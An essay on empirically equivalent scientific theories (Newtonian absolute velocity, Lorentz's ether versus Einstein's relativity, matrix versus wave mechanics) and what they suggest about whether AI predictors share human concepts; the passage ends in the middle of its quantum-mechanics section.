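# Scientific theories that predict the same things but describe different worlds, and what they suggest about the concepts of AI systems

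## Same predictions, different worlds: the question and its terms

Two scientific theories are empirically equivalent when they make the same predictions about every possible observation, but they may still differ about what the world contains. Physics has produced several such pairs, or pairs that come close. In the early twentieth century, Hendrik Lorentz and Albert Einstein had theories that gave the same results for moving clocks and measuring rods, but only Lorentz's included an ether (a medium filling all of space, through which light travels). Physicists today use the same quantum mechanics but disagree about what it describes. Philosophers of science have long asked whether success in prediction can settle what exists. The question has since come up in artificial intelligence, where researchers build systems largely by training them to predict, and want to know whether such a system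 will divide the world into objects and properties that people would recognise.

A theory is, roughly, a set of laws together with the situations those laws allow. Its ontology is the objects, properties and relations that must exist if the theory is true. Whether two empirically equivalent theories can really disagree depends on how one makes this rough definition precise. The logical positivists, a movement that began in Vienna and Berlin in the 1910s and 1920s, held that a theory's whole literal content lies in its sentences about observable things. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Realism and Antirealism* explains that, on this view, two theories with the same observable content differ only in wording. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen instead identified a theory with its models, the structures in which its laws hold. A model might contain both billiard balls and molecules,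 and its observable part is what remains when the molecules are removed. Two theories are then empirically equivalent when the observable parts of their models match, and they can still contradict each other about everything else.

Philosophers speak of underdetermination when the evidence does not settle which of several incompatible theories is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* gives the example of someone who spent $10 on apples at $1 each and oranges at $2 each. That rules out six oranges, but the person could have bought one orange and eight apples, or two oranges and six apples. Looking in the bag would settle the matter, but in harder cases nobody can make such a check.

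### Newton's universe, at rest and in motion

Isaac Newton's mechanics is the simplest such case. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Newton’s Views on Space, Time, and Motion*, Newton defined a body's true motion as its motion through absolute space. He took that space to be fixed and to exist independently of the bodies in it. His best-known argument for absolute space uses a spinning bucket of water. The water climbs the sides even when it turns along with the bucket, so its rotation relative to the bucket cannot be the cause. Newton concluded that the water must be rotating relative to space itself.

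If absolute space exists, every body has an absolute velocity, and so does the centre of gravity of the solar system. Newton supposed that this centre was at rest. Van Fraassen's *To Save the Phenomena* (1980), a chapter of his book *The Scientific Image*, sets an infinite family of rivals beside Newton's version. Each keeps all of Newton's laws and adds that the centre of gravity moves with some constant absolute velocity v. (Everything else in the universe has to receive the same extra velocity, or the solar system would drift visibly against the stars.)

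To see why no observation separates these theories, write xᵢ for the position of body i in absolute space at time t in Newton's version, and x′ᵢ = xᵢ + vt for its position in the moving version. For any two bodies i and j:

x′ᵢ − x′ⱼ = (xᵢ + vt) − (xⱼ + vt) = xᵢ − xⱼ

d²x′ᵢ/dt² = d²(xᵢ + vt)/dt² = d²xᵢ/dt²

The first line implies that the bodies are equally far apart in both versions at every moment, so their relative velocities also match. The second implies that each body has the same acceleration in both. Newton's law of motion equates force with mass times acceleration, and gravitational force depends only on masses and distances, so if the law holds for one set of positions, it holds for the other. Whatever the value of v, a clock hand points to the same mark when a given planet crosses a given star. The velocity drops out because it is constant. An acceleration would have observable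 effects, which is why the surface of the water gives evidence of rotation.

The result needs two assumptions, and Manero, Muciño and Okon (2026) dispute how much those assumptions prove. They first point out, in *On the detection of absolute velocity in a Newtonian universe*, that forces might have depended on absolute velocity. They describe a variant of Newtonian gravity in which the strength of the attraction between two particles varies with the absolute speed of their centre of mass. This force obeys Newton's third law and treats all places and directions alike, and under it the planets' orbits would carry information about v.

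They mainly dispute the other assumption, that only relative quantities are observable. Suppose a measuring device and a target of equal mass collide head-on and rebound elastically. They exchange velocities, so the device ends up with the target's original absolute velocity. If ten metres per second were added to every initial velocity, the device's final velocity would increase by the same amount. In a sense, the device has recorded an absolute velocity. Nobody could read this record off a dial, because a needle's position against a dial is a relative quantity, but Newton's laws don't require a record to take that form.

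The philosopher John Roberts argued in 2008 that a person could not make a usable record of her absolute velocity, even if she could sense it. If Sally sensed hers and wrote it in a letter to Harry, an extra push to the whole universe would change her velocity but not the ink on the page, and the letter would be false. Manero and colleagues answer that this limit is a fact about how human beings communicate and does not follow from Newtonian mechanics. They seem right about the logic, though they do not claim to have shown that absolute velocity is detectable. Empirical equivalence is therefore always relative to a decision about what counts as an observation. If an observation is anything that a person could put in a letter or type into a computer, Newton's theory yields the same observations for every v.

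A natural response is to drop v altogether. Acuña, in *Artificial Examples of Empirical Equivalence*, calls it a superfluous parameter because it plays no part in deriving any prediction; philosophers also call this surplus structure. In the early twentieth century, mathematicians and physicists worked out a framework that does without it, neo-Newtonian space-time. This framework defines whether two simultaneous events happen in the same place, but not whether an event today happens in the same place as one yesterday. Without sameness of place over time, there is no absolute velocity, but acceleration can still be defined. Suppose a particle is at rest in one unaccelerated frame of reference at the start of an interval and in another at the end. Its average acceleration is the second frame's velocity relative to the first, divided by the elapsed time, and this definition doesn't use absolute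 space. Acuña concludes that van Fraassen's family of theories arose only because the original theory was badly formulated. How many pairs of rivals can't be resolved by this kind of reformulation is a separate dispute.

Van Dyck argues in *Constructive Empiricism and the Argument from Underdetermination* that van Fraassen used the example to show that a theory can be empirically adequate, meaning correct about everything observable, without being true. One clear case, even an artificial one, is enough to show this. Many readers have wrongly thought he was trying to show that belief in scientific theories is irrational. He needed the distinction between adequacy and truth for constructive empiricism, his view that "Science aims to give us theories which are empirically adequate" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructive Empiricism*) and that accepting a theory involves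 believing only that it is empirically adequate.

### The evidence so far and all possible evidence

No observation will ever distinguish Newton's theory with v at zero from the same theory with v at a thousand kilometres per second. Other pairs of rival theories fit the evidence in hand, but some observation not yet made would distinguish them. The philosopher Larry Sklar called this transient underdetermination.

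Curve-fitting shows how easily different theories can fit the same data. Suppose n measurements, made at the points x₁ to xₙ, lie on a curve f(x). For any number c, the curve f(x) + c(x − x₁)(x − x₂)…(x − xₙ) also passes through all of them, because the added term is zero at every measured point. One more measurement at a new point rules out all but one curve in this family, but infinitely many other curves still pass through the enlarged set.

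In the history of optics, the theory that light is a stream of particles and the theory that it is a wave both accounted for refraction, the bending of light as it enters water. But the particle theory implied that light travels faster in water than in air, while the wave theory implied that it travels more slowly. Léon Foucault's experiment of 1850 supported the wave theory, though the physicist Pierre Duhem later objected that a determined physicist could have rebuilt the particle theory to fit the result. Some of the best-known rival theories in quantum physics also make slightly different predictions, but the experiments that could distinguish them are very hard to perform. Two AI systems with equal scores on a test are in the same position, because they agree on the questions in the test but may differ on others.

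### Predictors and their hidden variables

Most AI systems predict by assigning probabilities to possible observations. These probabilities make up a model's predictive distribution, and two models with the same predictive distribution are the statistical counterpart of two empirically equivalent theories. The unobservable part of a theory corresponds to a model's latent variables, which nobody observes directly and which the model uses to explain the observations. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) gives as examples the bias of a die, which explains a run of rolls, and the temperature of a gas, which explains why separate portions of it behave alike.

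Equal predictive distributions can rest on very different latent variables. Suppose one forecaster believes that a coin has a fixed but unknown bias, and starts by treating every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely. Another believes that no bias exists and that an urn decides each toss. The urn begins with one red and one black ball. At each toss someone draws a ball at random, announces heads for red and tails for black, and puts it back with another ball of the same colour. After seven heads in ten tosses, both forecasters put the probability of heads on the next toss at 8/12. In general both give (k + 1)/(n + 2) after k heads in n tosses, and they assign the same probability to every possible sequence. Yet only the first forecaster's world contains a hidden quantity that stays constant from the start, since the urn gains a ball at every toss.

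Researchers use the phrase "world model" for whatever inside a system plays the role of a theory. The survey *World Models* (2026) describes it as a compact representation of an environment that an agent can use to predict how the environment will change. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) give a stricter definition in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, using the example of a robot vacuum cleaner whose camera feeds a neural network. By their definition, the network contains a world model if some simple function of its internal activity gives the robot's position on a floor plan of the room, and no equally simple function of the raw camera image does so as well. They don't consider accurate prediction enough, because a program could predict every position in a game of tic-tac-toe from a table of stored move sequences, and it would be odd to say that the table contains a model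 of the game. In a broader usage, a world model is whatever internal variables and rules a system uses to produce its predictions, including the stored table. This usage is more convenient for comparing ontologies because it does not assume that the system's variables resemble human ones, such as position on a floor plan.

### What it means to share concepts

Two predictors share concepts in the most literal sense when they have the same internal variables. For example, two weather models might each have one variable for air pressure and another for humidity. This standard is demanding. If one network stores a planet's position as x and y, and another stores it as x + y and x − y, they have no variable in common, but it would be unreasonable to say that they have different concepts of its position.

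Those two networks are related by a translation, a rule that expresses every variable of one in terms of the other's. Half the sum of the second network's two numbers is x, and half their difference is y. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025) sets out a theorem that guarantees this kind of translation, under two conditions, for networks that compute their predictions from internal representations in one standard form. If two such networks have equal predictive distributions, and the inputs and outputs are varied enough to exercise every dimension of the representation, then an invertible linear transformation turns one network's representation into the other's. *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (2026) adds that separately trained networks almost never have exactly equal distributions, so practical use requires a result about nearly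 equal ones.

Outside such families, translation can fail. Neither the number of red balls in the urn after a thousand draws nor the coin's supposed bias determines the other, though the number of red balls can be used to estimate the bias with an uncertainty of a percentage point or two.

A third standard is how a predictor handles a new task, rather than which variables it uses. Kepler's ellipses predicted the planets' positions very well but were of no use for other problems, whereas Newton's laws implied the ellipses and also applied to many other problems. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a network on simulated orbits until it predicted them accurately, then trained it further on a few examples of the forces involved. The way it generalized from those examples bore no resemblance to Newton's law of gravity.

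Two networks can disagree on new tasks even when there is a perfect translation between them. Suppose the network that stores x and y and the network that stores x + y and x − y both tend to learn rules that use only one stored variable. Both are given the same two examples, (1, 1) labelled "yes" and (−1, −1) labelled "no". The first may learn "yes when x is positive" and the second "yes when x + y is positive", and they then give opposite answers for (1, −3). A learner's tendency to generalise in one way when the data allow several is called its inductive bias. The philosopher Nelson Goodman's riddle about the invented colour word "grue" also depends on the data allowing more than one generalisation.

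By these standards, van Fraassen's rival Newtonians are close to each other. They use the same variables, can translate between their descriptions by adding or subtracting vt, and would approach a new problem in the same way. They disagree over the value of one quantity. A believer in absolute space and a believer in neo-Newtonian space-time are further apart, because translation between them works in only one direction. Everything in the neo-Newtonian's description can be expressed in Newton's terms, but the neo-Newtonian has no equivalent for "the same place as yesterday".

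### The argument from precedent

These cases suggest an argument about AI, which one can set out as three premises and a conclusion.

1. Physicists whose theories made equal predictions have held different ontologies.
2. If so, equal success in prediction does not guarantee a shared ontology.
3. An AI system that predicts as well as people do stands to them as one of those physicists stood to another.
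4. Therefore an AI system that predicts as well as people do may hold an ontology that people do not share.

Wentworth and Lorell come closest to making this argument in print. They start from a problem, which they associate with the philosopher W. V. O. Quine, that models with exactly the same testable predictions can have radically different internal structures. They raise it for humans and AI systems as well as for people from different cultures. The wording above leaves some things open. The equal predictions in the first premise may cover all possible evidence or only the evidence that the physicists had. The third premise compares a machine with people who had the same senses and much the same schooling as their rivals. The ontology in the conclusion might be unshared because the variables differ, because no translation exists, or because the system would apply its concepts to a new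 task in a way that no physicist would.

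## 1892 to 1911: Lorentz's ether and Einstein's relativity

The Dutch physicist Lorentz (1853–1928) maintained to the end of his life that his ether theory and Einstein's special relativity had the same observable consequences and that the choice between them was a matter of taste. But he took more than a decade to build his theory, and completed it only after reading Einstein.

By the 1890s physicists knew that light was an electromagnetic wave that obeyed James Clerk Maxwell's equations, and most of them assumed that it needed a medium, the ether. No part of Lorentz's ether moved relative to any other part, and matter passed through it without disturbing it. Electric and magnetic fields were states of this ether. Matter contained small charged particles, which Lorentz later called electrons, and these were its only link to the ether, since they both produced the fields and were pushed by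 them. The theory assumed Newton's space and time, with a single true time for everyone. Maxwell's equations held in the frame of reference in which the ether was at rest. The Earth moves round the Sun at about 30 kilometres per second, a ten-thousandth of the speed of light, so an ether wind should blow through every laboratory.

### The Michelson-Morley experiment

Albert Michelson designed an instrument to detect this wind. It splits a beam of light in two, sends the halves along perpendicular arms of equal length, and brings them back together with mirrors. The recombined light forms bright and dark bands called fringes. If one half falls behind the other by a whole wavelength, the pattern shifts by one fringe.

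Let L be the length of each arm, c the speed of light through the ether and v the speed of the apparatus. Along the direction of motion, light gains on the far mirror at speed c − v and returns at c + v. Across it, the light has to follow a slanting path, and by Pythagoras's theorem its speed along the arm is √(c² − v²). The two round trips take:

along: L/(c − v) + L/(c + v) = (2L/c) / (1 − v²/c²)

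across: 2L/√(c² − v²) = (2L/c) / √(1 − v²/c²)

The trip along the direction of motion takes about (L/c)(v²/c²) longer than the trip across it, and light travels Lv²/c² in that time. If L is 11 metres and v/c is 0.0001, that distance is 0.11 micrometres. Turning the apparatus by 90 degrees swaps the two arms and doubles the effect to 0.22 micrometres. Yellow light has a wavelength of about 0.55 micrometres, so the fringes should move by 0.22/0.55, or 0.4 of a fringe.

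Michelson's first apparatus, in 1881, had much shorter arms. He had also overlooked the light's slanting path, which halved the expected shift and left it barely above the errors of measurement. In 1887 he tried again with the chemist Edward Morley. As they describe in *On the relative motion of the earth and the luminiferous æther*, they mounted the mirrors on a massive stone floating on mercury and reflected the light back and forth to make its path about ten times as long as before. The stone turned once every six minutes while an observer read the position of the fringes at sixteen marks. Michelson and Morley expected a shift of 0.4 of a fringe, but the shift they found was certainly less than a twentieth of that and probably less than a fortieth.

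Since the shift depends on the square of the speed, the limit on the speed was looser. Michelson and Morley concluded that the Earth was probably moving through the ether at less than a sixth of its orbital speed. They allowed that the solar system's motion might have cancelled the Earth's orbital motion on those few days in July, but thought this unlikely.

### A shorter arm

To reconcile this result with a stationary ether, Lorentz suggested in *The Relative Motion of the Earth and the Aether* (1892) that a solid body moving through the ether becomes shorter in the direction of its motion. He had found no other way to do so. The Irish physicist George FitzGerald had made the same suggestion in 1889. In the later, exact form of the hypothesis, the body's length is multiplied by √(1 − v²/c²). With that factor included, the first of the two formulas above becomes identical to the second, so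 the two beams return together however the apparatus is turned.

At the Earth's orbital speed, the contraction is one part in two hundred million. An 11-metre arm would shorten by 55 millionths of a millimetre, and the Earth's diameter by about 6 centimetres. No ruler could reveal this, because a ruler laid alongside would shrink in the same proportion.

Lorentz had a reason for the contraction hypothesis besides its usefulness. The size of a solid depends on the forces between its molecules, and he thought that the ether might transmit those forces as it transmits electric ones. He had already calculated how electric forces change when a set of charges moves together through the ether. If molecular forces change in the same way, a moving solid must be shorter along the line of motion for its molecules to stay in balance, by exactly the amount that Michelson's result required. Lorentz admitted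 that nobody knew what molecular forces were, and that an expansion across the line of motion would explain the experiment equally well. Einstein complained in 1907 that the contraction seemed an artificial way of saving the theory. That is a little unfair, given the argument from molecular forces, but in 1892 no second experiment supported the hypothesis.

### Local time and corresponding states

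Other experimenters looked for effects proportional to v/c, which would be ten thousand times larger than those proportional to its square, and found none. In 1895 Lorentz explained why using a quantity he called local time, t′ = t − vx/c², where t is the true time and x is a position measured along the direction of motion. If one ignores terms in v²/c² and replaces t with t′, the equations for fields in a moving system have the same form as those for a system at rest. At any given true time, the local times of two places 3,000 kilometres apart along the Earth's path differ by one microsecond. Lorentz regarded local time as a mathematical device and did not suppose that any clock would show it.

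Between 1899 and 1904 he replaced this approximation with exact equations, which physicists now call the Lorentz transformation:

x′ = γ(x − vt), y′ = y, z′ = z, t′ = γ(t − vx/c²), where γ = 1/√(1 − v²/c²)

Here x and t belong to the frame in which the ether is at rest. Lorentz used these variables to prove what he called the theorem of corresponding states, which Bradley (2019) sets out in *The Non-Equivalence of Einstein and Lorentz*. According to the theorem, if Maxwell's equations allow an arrangement of fields in empty space, they also allow a second arrangement, in which certain combinations of the electric and magnetic fields depend on x′ and t′ exactly as the original fields depended on x and t.

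Most optical experiments produce a pattern of light and dark for someone to observe. In the dark places the fields stay at zero, whichever time variable one uses. The theorem therefore implies that the pattern in a moving apparatus is the pattern for an apparatus at rest, squeezed along the direction of motion. If the mirrors and screens kept their shape, an observer would see the pattern move relative to them. Lorentz needed a further physical assumption, that matter set in motion rearranges itself so as to produce the corresponding state. This assumption, which historians call the generalised contraction hypothesis, includes the shortening of 1892 but also implies, for example, that the electrons in a lamp oscillate more slowly when the lamp is moving. It holds if the laws governing matter keep their form under the Lorentz transformation, as Maxwell's equations do, a property physicists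 call Lorentz invariance.

The French mathematician Henri Poincaré saw from about 1900 that local time had a physical meaning. Suppose two people with clocks, a distance x apart, are moving through the ether at speed v along the line that joins them, but believe they are at rest. The one behind sends a flash of light at noon. The one in front assumes the light took x/c to reach him, so he sets his clock to noon plus x/c. But he was moving away from the flash, so the light really took x/(c − v), which is about x/c + vx/c². His clock is therefore slow by about vx/c², which means it shows local time. No signal that travels at the speed of light will reveal the error, because they will misjudge its travel time in the same way.

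In *On the dynamics of the electron* (1905), Poincaré also remarked that contraction alone would explain Michelson's experiment and all others done by then, but would not be enough if the principle of relativity held without exception. Lorentz did not accept until after 1905 that moving observers would actually measure x′ and t′, and he took the idea from Einstein, not from Poincaré.

### The same equations without an ether

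In 1905 Einstein assumed that the laws of physics are the same in every unaccelerated frame of reference, and that light in empty space travels at the same speed whatever the motion of its source. From these assumptions he derived the transformation that Lorentz had already found. For Einstein, x′ and t′ are position and time in the second frame, and they are no less true than x and t.

The Michelson-Morley result then needs hardly any explanation. In the frame of the laboratory both arms are 11 metres long and light travels at c in every direction, so the beams return together. In a frame where the laboratory is moving, one arm is shorter, and the formulas are the same as Lorentz's.

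In 1908 Hermann Minkowski gave the theory its geometrical form. Two frames in relative motion disagree about the distance x between two events and about the time t between them, but by substituting the transformation one can check that

c²t′² − x′² = c²t² − x²

so they agree about this combination. (The distances in the other two directions do not change.) In Minkowski's space-time this quantity is fundamental, and the division into space and time depends on the frame.

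The difference in ontology is easiest to see in a measurement. Suppose a rod ten metres long is at rest in the ether, and an observer flies along it at six-tenths of the speed of light, so that √(1 − v²/c²) is 0.8. Relativity implies that she will measure eight metres. Lorentz's theory predicts the same result but explains it differently. Her motion has shortened her metre sticks to 80 centimetres, so the rod is 12.5 of them long. To measure it, she must mark the positions of both ends at the same moment, but she set her clocks by light signals, which left them out of step. She therefore marks the forward end too late. By then her measuring stick has moved forward another 3.6 metres, or 4.5 of her shortened metres, so she measures 12.5 − 4.5 = 8.

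For Lorentz, forces in the ether have shortened her sticks, the rod has kept its length, and her result is an error caused by badly set clocks. If she were at rest in the ether and the rod were moving, the rod really would be shorter and her result would be correct. In Einstein's theory, each body is shorter in a frame in which it moves, just as a building has a different width from different angles, and there is no fact about which of the two has really contracted.

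### How the predictions became equal

Contraction by itself did not make the theories equivalent. In 1932 Roy Kennedy and Edward Thorndike repeated Michelson's experiment with arms of unequal length, L₁ and L₂. Even with contraction, the two beams return at times that differ by

2(L₁ − L₂) / (c√(1 − v²/c²))

This delay depends on v, which changes as the Earth rotates and orbits the Sun. The fringes should therefore have drifted over the months, unless the light source also slowed by the factor √(1 − v²/c²), keeping the number of oscillations in the delay constant. The fringes did not drift. Adding contraction and the slowing of clocks to Lorentz's original ideas gives what the philosopher Adolf Grünbaum called the "doubly amended ether theory", which accounts for all the optical experiments.

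In 1902 Frederick Trouton hung a condenser, a pair of metal plates that stores electric charge, in a sensitive balance to see whether it would jolt when he charged it. A charged condenser moving through the ether has momentum in its fields, so if nothing else about it changes, the plates must recoil. Lorentz's theory of 1904 predicted a jolt, but one far too small for Trouton's apparatus to detect. (For one joule of energy and a one-kilogram condenser, the change of speed would be roughly a third of a trillionth of a metre per second.) Relativity predicts no jolt. Energy E has mass E/c², so charging the condenser makes it slightly heavier, and the extra momentum equals that of the extra mass moving at the old speed.

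In 1904, therefore, Lorentz did not yet have a theory empirically equivalent to relativity. The historian of physics Michel Janssen argues that full equivalence required at least a third amendment, the inertia of energy, and in the end all of relativity's relations between energy, momentum and mass. Lorentz in effect adopted them. Janssen objects that Lorentz kept an ether and a true time, which became harder to detect with every amendment. He does not think the amendments made the theory untestable, since each had the same testable consequences as in Einstein's theory.

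This history makes the case a weaker precedent for AI systems, because Lorentz and Einstein did not reach all of their shared predictions independently. Lorentz removed the last differences by adopting results from Einstein's theory. An AI system trained to match human predictions might be in a similar position, but one that learned from nature alone would not.

In the second condenser experiment, in 1903, Trouton and H. R. Noble tested whether a charged condenser would turn as it moved through the ether. The electric forces on its plates should have twisted it, but it did not turn. According to Lorentz, motion through the ether also alters the mechanical forces that keep the plates apart, which then produce an equal and opposite twist. In Max Laue's relativistic account of 1911, the same two twists appear together in frames where the condenser is moving, but neither exists in the condenser's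 own frame.

Walter Kaufmann measured how the mass of fast electrons from radioactive material grows with their speed, which tested Max Abraham's theory against a prediction that Lorentz and Einstein shared. Abraham had proposed that the electron was a rigid sphere whose mass was due entirely to its electromagnetic field. Lorentz's electron flattened as it moved, and its mass grew by the factor γ, as in Einstein's theory. Kaufmann's results seemed to favour Abraham, though later experiments favoured Lorentz and Einstein. When Max Planck reviewed the matter in 1906, he grouped Lorentz with Einstein, in opposition to Abraham.

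Lorentz lost a possible explanation for the Lorentz invariance of matter in the dispute. Abraham and Poincaré had shown that his electron could not be purely electromagnetic, and Poincaré added a force of some other kind to hold it together. If everything in matter had been electromagnetic, its Lorentz invariance would have followed from Maxwell's equations. Lorentz now had to assume the invariance separately for the other forces.

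### Was it only a matter of taste?

Many physicists have felt that an undetectable ether is unnecessary. The philosopher John Norton used this to argue that Lorentz's and Einstein's theories do not really compete. He suggested that the ether's state of rest is surplus structure, and that without it Lorentz's theory is just a variant of Einstein's.

Bradley shows that removing the ether's state of rest from Lorentz's theory does not produce Einstein's. Removing absolute rest from Newton's theory of gravity leaves its laws unchanged in neo-Newtonian space-time. The same change to Lorentz's theory also gives neo-Newtonian space-time, not Minkowski's. All observers there still agree about which events are simultaneous, so velocities simply add. Light that travels at c for one observer travels at some other speed for an observer moving relative to the first, and Maxwell's equations cannot hold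 for both. To get Einstein's theory, one also has to change what simultaneity is. The ether had an explanatory role in Lorentz's theory, since its interaction with matter was supposed to explain why nobody could detect it.

Bradley considers the reply that Newtonian space-time could be seen as Minkowski's with something extra. She grants that this may be formally possible, but objects that Lorentz did not understand his theory in this way. That seems right as a reading of Lorentz. Still, one can certainly take Einstein's theory, pick out one frame, and call it the ether's, so Einstein's theory can be translated into Lorentz's but not the reverse. A Lorentzian can express everything a relativist says, while a relativist has no variable that corresponds to being at rest in the ether.

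Einstein's theory is still simpler in one exact sense, because Minkowski space-time has less structure than Newtonian space-time. Every transformation that leaves Newtonian space-time unchanged also leaves Minkowski's unchanged, but the reverse is not true. Acuña prefers Einstein's theory on similar grounds. He argues that the laws in Lorentz's theory have symmetries that its space and time lack, and that this gives reason to suspect that the ether represents nothing physical. Bradley replies that physicists chose between the theories long before anyone compared their structures this way, and that a simple space-time is only one of the things one might want from a theory. Someone who cared more about keeping a universal time could accept the comparison and stay with Lorentz.

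Janssen (2002), in *Reconsidering a Scientific Revolution*, raises an objection to Lorentz's theory that is harder to dismiss as a matter of taste. In Lorentz's theory, it is an unexplained coincidence that the laws for fields and the laws for matter are both Lorentz invariant. In Einstein's theory, they share this property because they are all laws about things in the same space-time. Janssen takes the match as evidence of a common source, which he thinks is Minkowski space-time.

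The coincidence now involves more forces than it did in Lorentz's day. In the 1970s physicists at the CERN laboratory near Geneva kept muons, short-lived relatives of the electron, circulating at a speed for which γ is about 29, and the muons lasted about 29 times as long as muons at rest. Muons decay through the weak nuclear force, which nobody knew about in 1904. A follower of Lorentz has to add that motion through the ether also slows processes governed by this force, by exactly the same factor as those governed by the other forces.

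In 1905 Einstein himself objected to a smaller coincidence. The same current flows in a coil of wire whether a magnet moves towards the coil or the coil moves towards the magnet. In Lorentz's theory these are different processes if the stationary object is at rest in the ether. A moving magnet creates an electric field that drives the charges in the wire, whereas a moving coil carries its charges through a magnetic field, which pushes them. In relativity the two cases are one process described from two frames of reference.

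Evidence from elsewhere in physics may also bear on the choice between Lorentz and Einstein. In *Another look at empirical equivalence and underdetermination of theory choice*, Acuña and Dieks (2014) apply to this case Larry Laudan and Jarrett Leplin's general argument that evidence can count for or against a theory without being among its predictions. They find the argument sound but limited, because it shows that science has tools that may eventually resolve such an impasse but does not guarantee that they will. Acuña has argued elsewhere that evidence of this kind does favour Einstein. The main candidate for such evidence is early quantum physics. For example, when light knocks electrons out of a metal, the energy of each electron depends on the light's colour and not on its brightness. This is hard to understand if light is a continuous wave in a medium, whereas special relativity includes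 no claim about what light consists of.

This seems a good reason to reject Lorentz's ether. It is a much weaker reason to reject a view that gives up the continuous medium and keeps only a preferred frame and a true time. The same is true of an argument by the philosopher Elie Zahar, who pointed out that special relativity led to general relativity, which made new and successful predictions. A theory's later usefulness is some evidence for its concepts, but Lorentz's followers could again adjust theirs.

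Aguilar Sandoval (2022), in *Scientific Measurement and the Case of Einstein vs Lorentz*, examines instead what persuaded physicists at the time, and credits Einstein's use of the speed of light, whose measured value had proved stable. That may help explain the consensus, but a Lorentzian would predict the same measurements.

### Forces, space-time and the preferred frame

Janssen's argument assumes that the structure of space-time can explain why rods contract. Some physicists and philosophers think instead that the behaviour of rods explains the structure of space-time. In 1976 John Bell, a physicist at CERN, described an atom with one electron circling a heavy nucleus, and calculated how the orbit would change if the nucleus accelerated gently. He used Maxwell's equations and the law of motion for fast electrons, and worked throughout in a single frame, which could have been any unaccelerated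 one. The orbit flattened by the factor √(1 − v²/c²), and the electron took longer to complete it, by the factor γ. The contraction was an effect of forces, much as Lorentz had hoped, but Bell didn't need to assume an ether to derive it.

The philosophers Harvey Brown and Oliver Pooley have generalized this approach. They hold that rods and clocks behave as they do because of the laws that govern their parts, and that Minkowski space-time only expresses the symmetry those laws share. If so, space-time cannot be the common source that Janssen was looking for. Einstein's followers would also have to accept the shared symmetry as a basic fact, and his theory would lose some of its advantage over Lorentz's.

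Einstein's theory still keeps some of its explanatory advantage. Bradley points out that in his theory the symmetries of the laws match those of space-time, so one can explain the other, whichever is more fundamental. In Lorentz's theory they do not match, and neither explains the other. Brown and Pooley's position is a stronger objection to Lorentz's theory than Janssen's is. If the structure of space and time is just the symmetries of the laws, then Lorentz invariant laws rule out an underlying Newtonian time, and Lorentz's theory is incoherent. Bradley thinks this goes too far. Even so, one can agree with Lorentz about why rods contract without needing his ether.

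People who defend a preferred frame today usually want it for some other purpose. The philosopher William Lane Craig is a presentist, meaning he holds that only what is present exists. Presentism requires a fact about what is happening now in distant places, and special relativity includes no such fact, so Craig has argued for a return to a version of Lorentz's theory. Balashov and Janssen reply in *Presentism and Relativity* (2003) that his version still leaves it a coincidence that all the laws are Lorentz invariant. Someone already convinced of presentism might accept that coincidence. Bell also took a preferred frame seriously, but because of quantum mechanics. Experiments on widely separated particles had shown correlations that seemed to require an influence faster than light, and he remarked in the 1980s that the least drastic way to make sense of them might be to go back to relativity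 as Lorentz and Poincaré had understood it.

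## 1925 to 1932: matrix mechanics and wave mechanics

Quantum mechanics began as two theories with very different accounts of the atom. In 1925 Werner Heisenberg, Max Born and Pascual Jordan, working in Göttingen, created matrix mechanics. In early 1926 Erwin Schrödinger, in Zurich, published wave mechanics. That March he offered a proof that the two were mathematically equivalent, though historians and philosophers still disagree about what he proved. By 1932 physicists had a single theory.

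Both theories were meant to replace Niels Bohr's 1913 model of the atom, in which an electron could circle the nucleus only in certain orbits. Bohr called these orbits stationary states, and each had its own energy. The atom gave off light only when the electron jumped from one state to another, and the light's frequency was the difference in energy divided by Planck's constant, h. This explained why a glowing gas gives off light at a few sharp frequencies, its spectral lines. The model did not explain why the states existed or what happened during a jump, and by 1924 physicists were relying on a collection of ad hoc rules.

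### The two theories in March 1926

Heisenberg left out the orbits, which nobody had observed, and worked with quantities that belong to the jumps. Where classical mechanics has a number for an electron's position, matrix mechanics has an infinite table, or matrix, Q. The entry Qⱼₖ, in row j and column k, belongs to the transition between states j and k. It oscillates at the frequency of the light from that transition, and the light's brightness depends on the square of its size. Another matrix, P, takes the place of momentum. Matrices multiply by the rule

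(QP)ⱼₖ = Qⱼ₀P₀ₖ + Qⱼ₁P₁ₖ + Qⱼ₂P₂ₖ + …

so QP and PQ are usually different. Born and Jordan (1925) wrote the theory's quantum condition as an equation between matrices:

QP − PQ = iħ1

Here i is the square root of −1, ħ is h/2π, and 1 is the matrix with ones along its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. No finite matrices satisfy this condition, because the diagonal entries of QP − PQ always add up to zero when Q and P are finite. To find an atom's energies, one writes the energy as a matrix H built from Q and P, and looks for a Q and P that make every entry off H's diagonal zero. The diagonal entries are then the energies of the stationary states.

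The matrices gave no picture of the atom in space. Most of their entries corresponded to a pair of states, and nothing in the theory described a single state. Heisenberg recalled in 1972 that "we did not know what the word 'state' could mean".

Schrödinger built on Louis de Broglie's proposal that matter has wave properties. He described an electron by a wave function ψ(x) that satisfies

−(ħ²/2m) d²ψ/dx² + V(x)ψ = Eψ

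where m is the electron's mass, V(x) its potential energy at position x, and E its total energy. For an electron bound to a nucleus, the equation has acceptable solutions only at certain values of E, much as a violin string has only certain notes. At all other values the solutions grow without limit far from the nucleus. For hydrogen, the allowed energies were the ones in Bohr's model.

Schrödinger thought the waves were real and the electron was a small vibrating cloud of charge. In June 1926 he settled on e|ψ|² as the density of charge at each point, where e is the electron's charge, replacing a formula from March that he later called a mistake. He thought an atom emitting light vibrated in two modes at once, rather than jumping from one to the other. The cloud swung back and forth at the difference between the two modes' frequencies, as two slightly out-of-tune notes produce a beat, and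 the light had that same frequency.

Schrödinger and Heisenberg disliked each other's theories. MacTutor's *Wave versus matrix mechanics* quotes Schrödinger as saying that the difficult algebra of matrix mechanics and the lack of anything to visualise had left him discouraged, "not to say repelled". Heisenberg wrote to Wolfgang Pauli in June 1926 that the more he thought about the physical part of Schrödinger's theory, the "more disgusting" he found it.

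### The harmonic oscillator in both theories

The two methods are easiest to compare on a particle of mass m attached to a spring. In classical mechanics it swings at an angular frequency ω (2π times the number of swings per second), and its energy is p²/2m + mω²x²/2.

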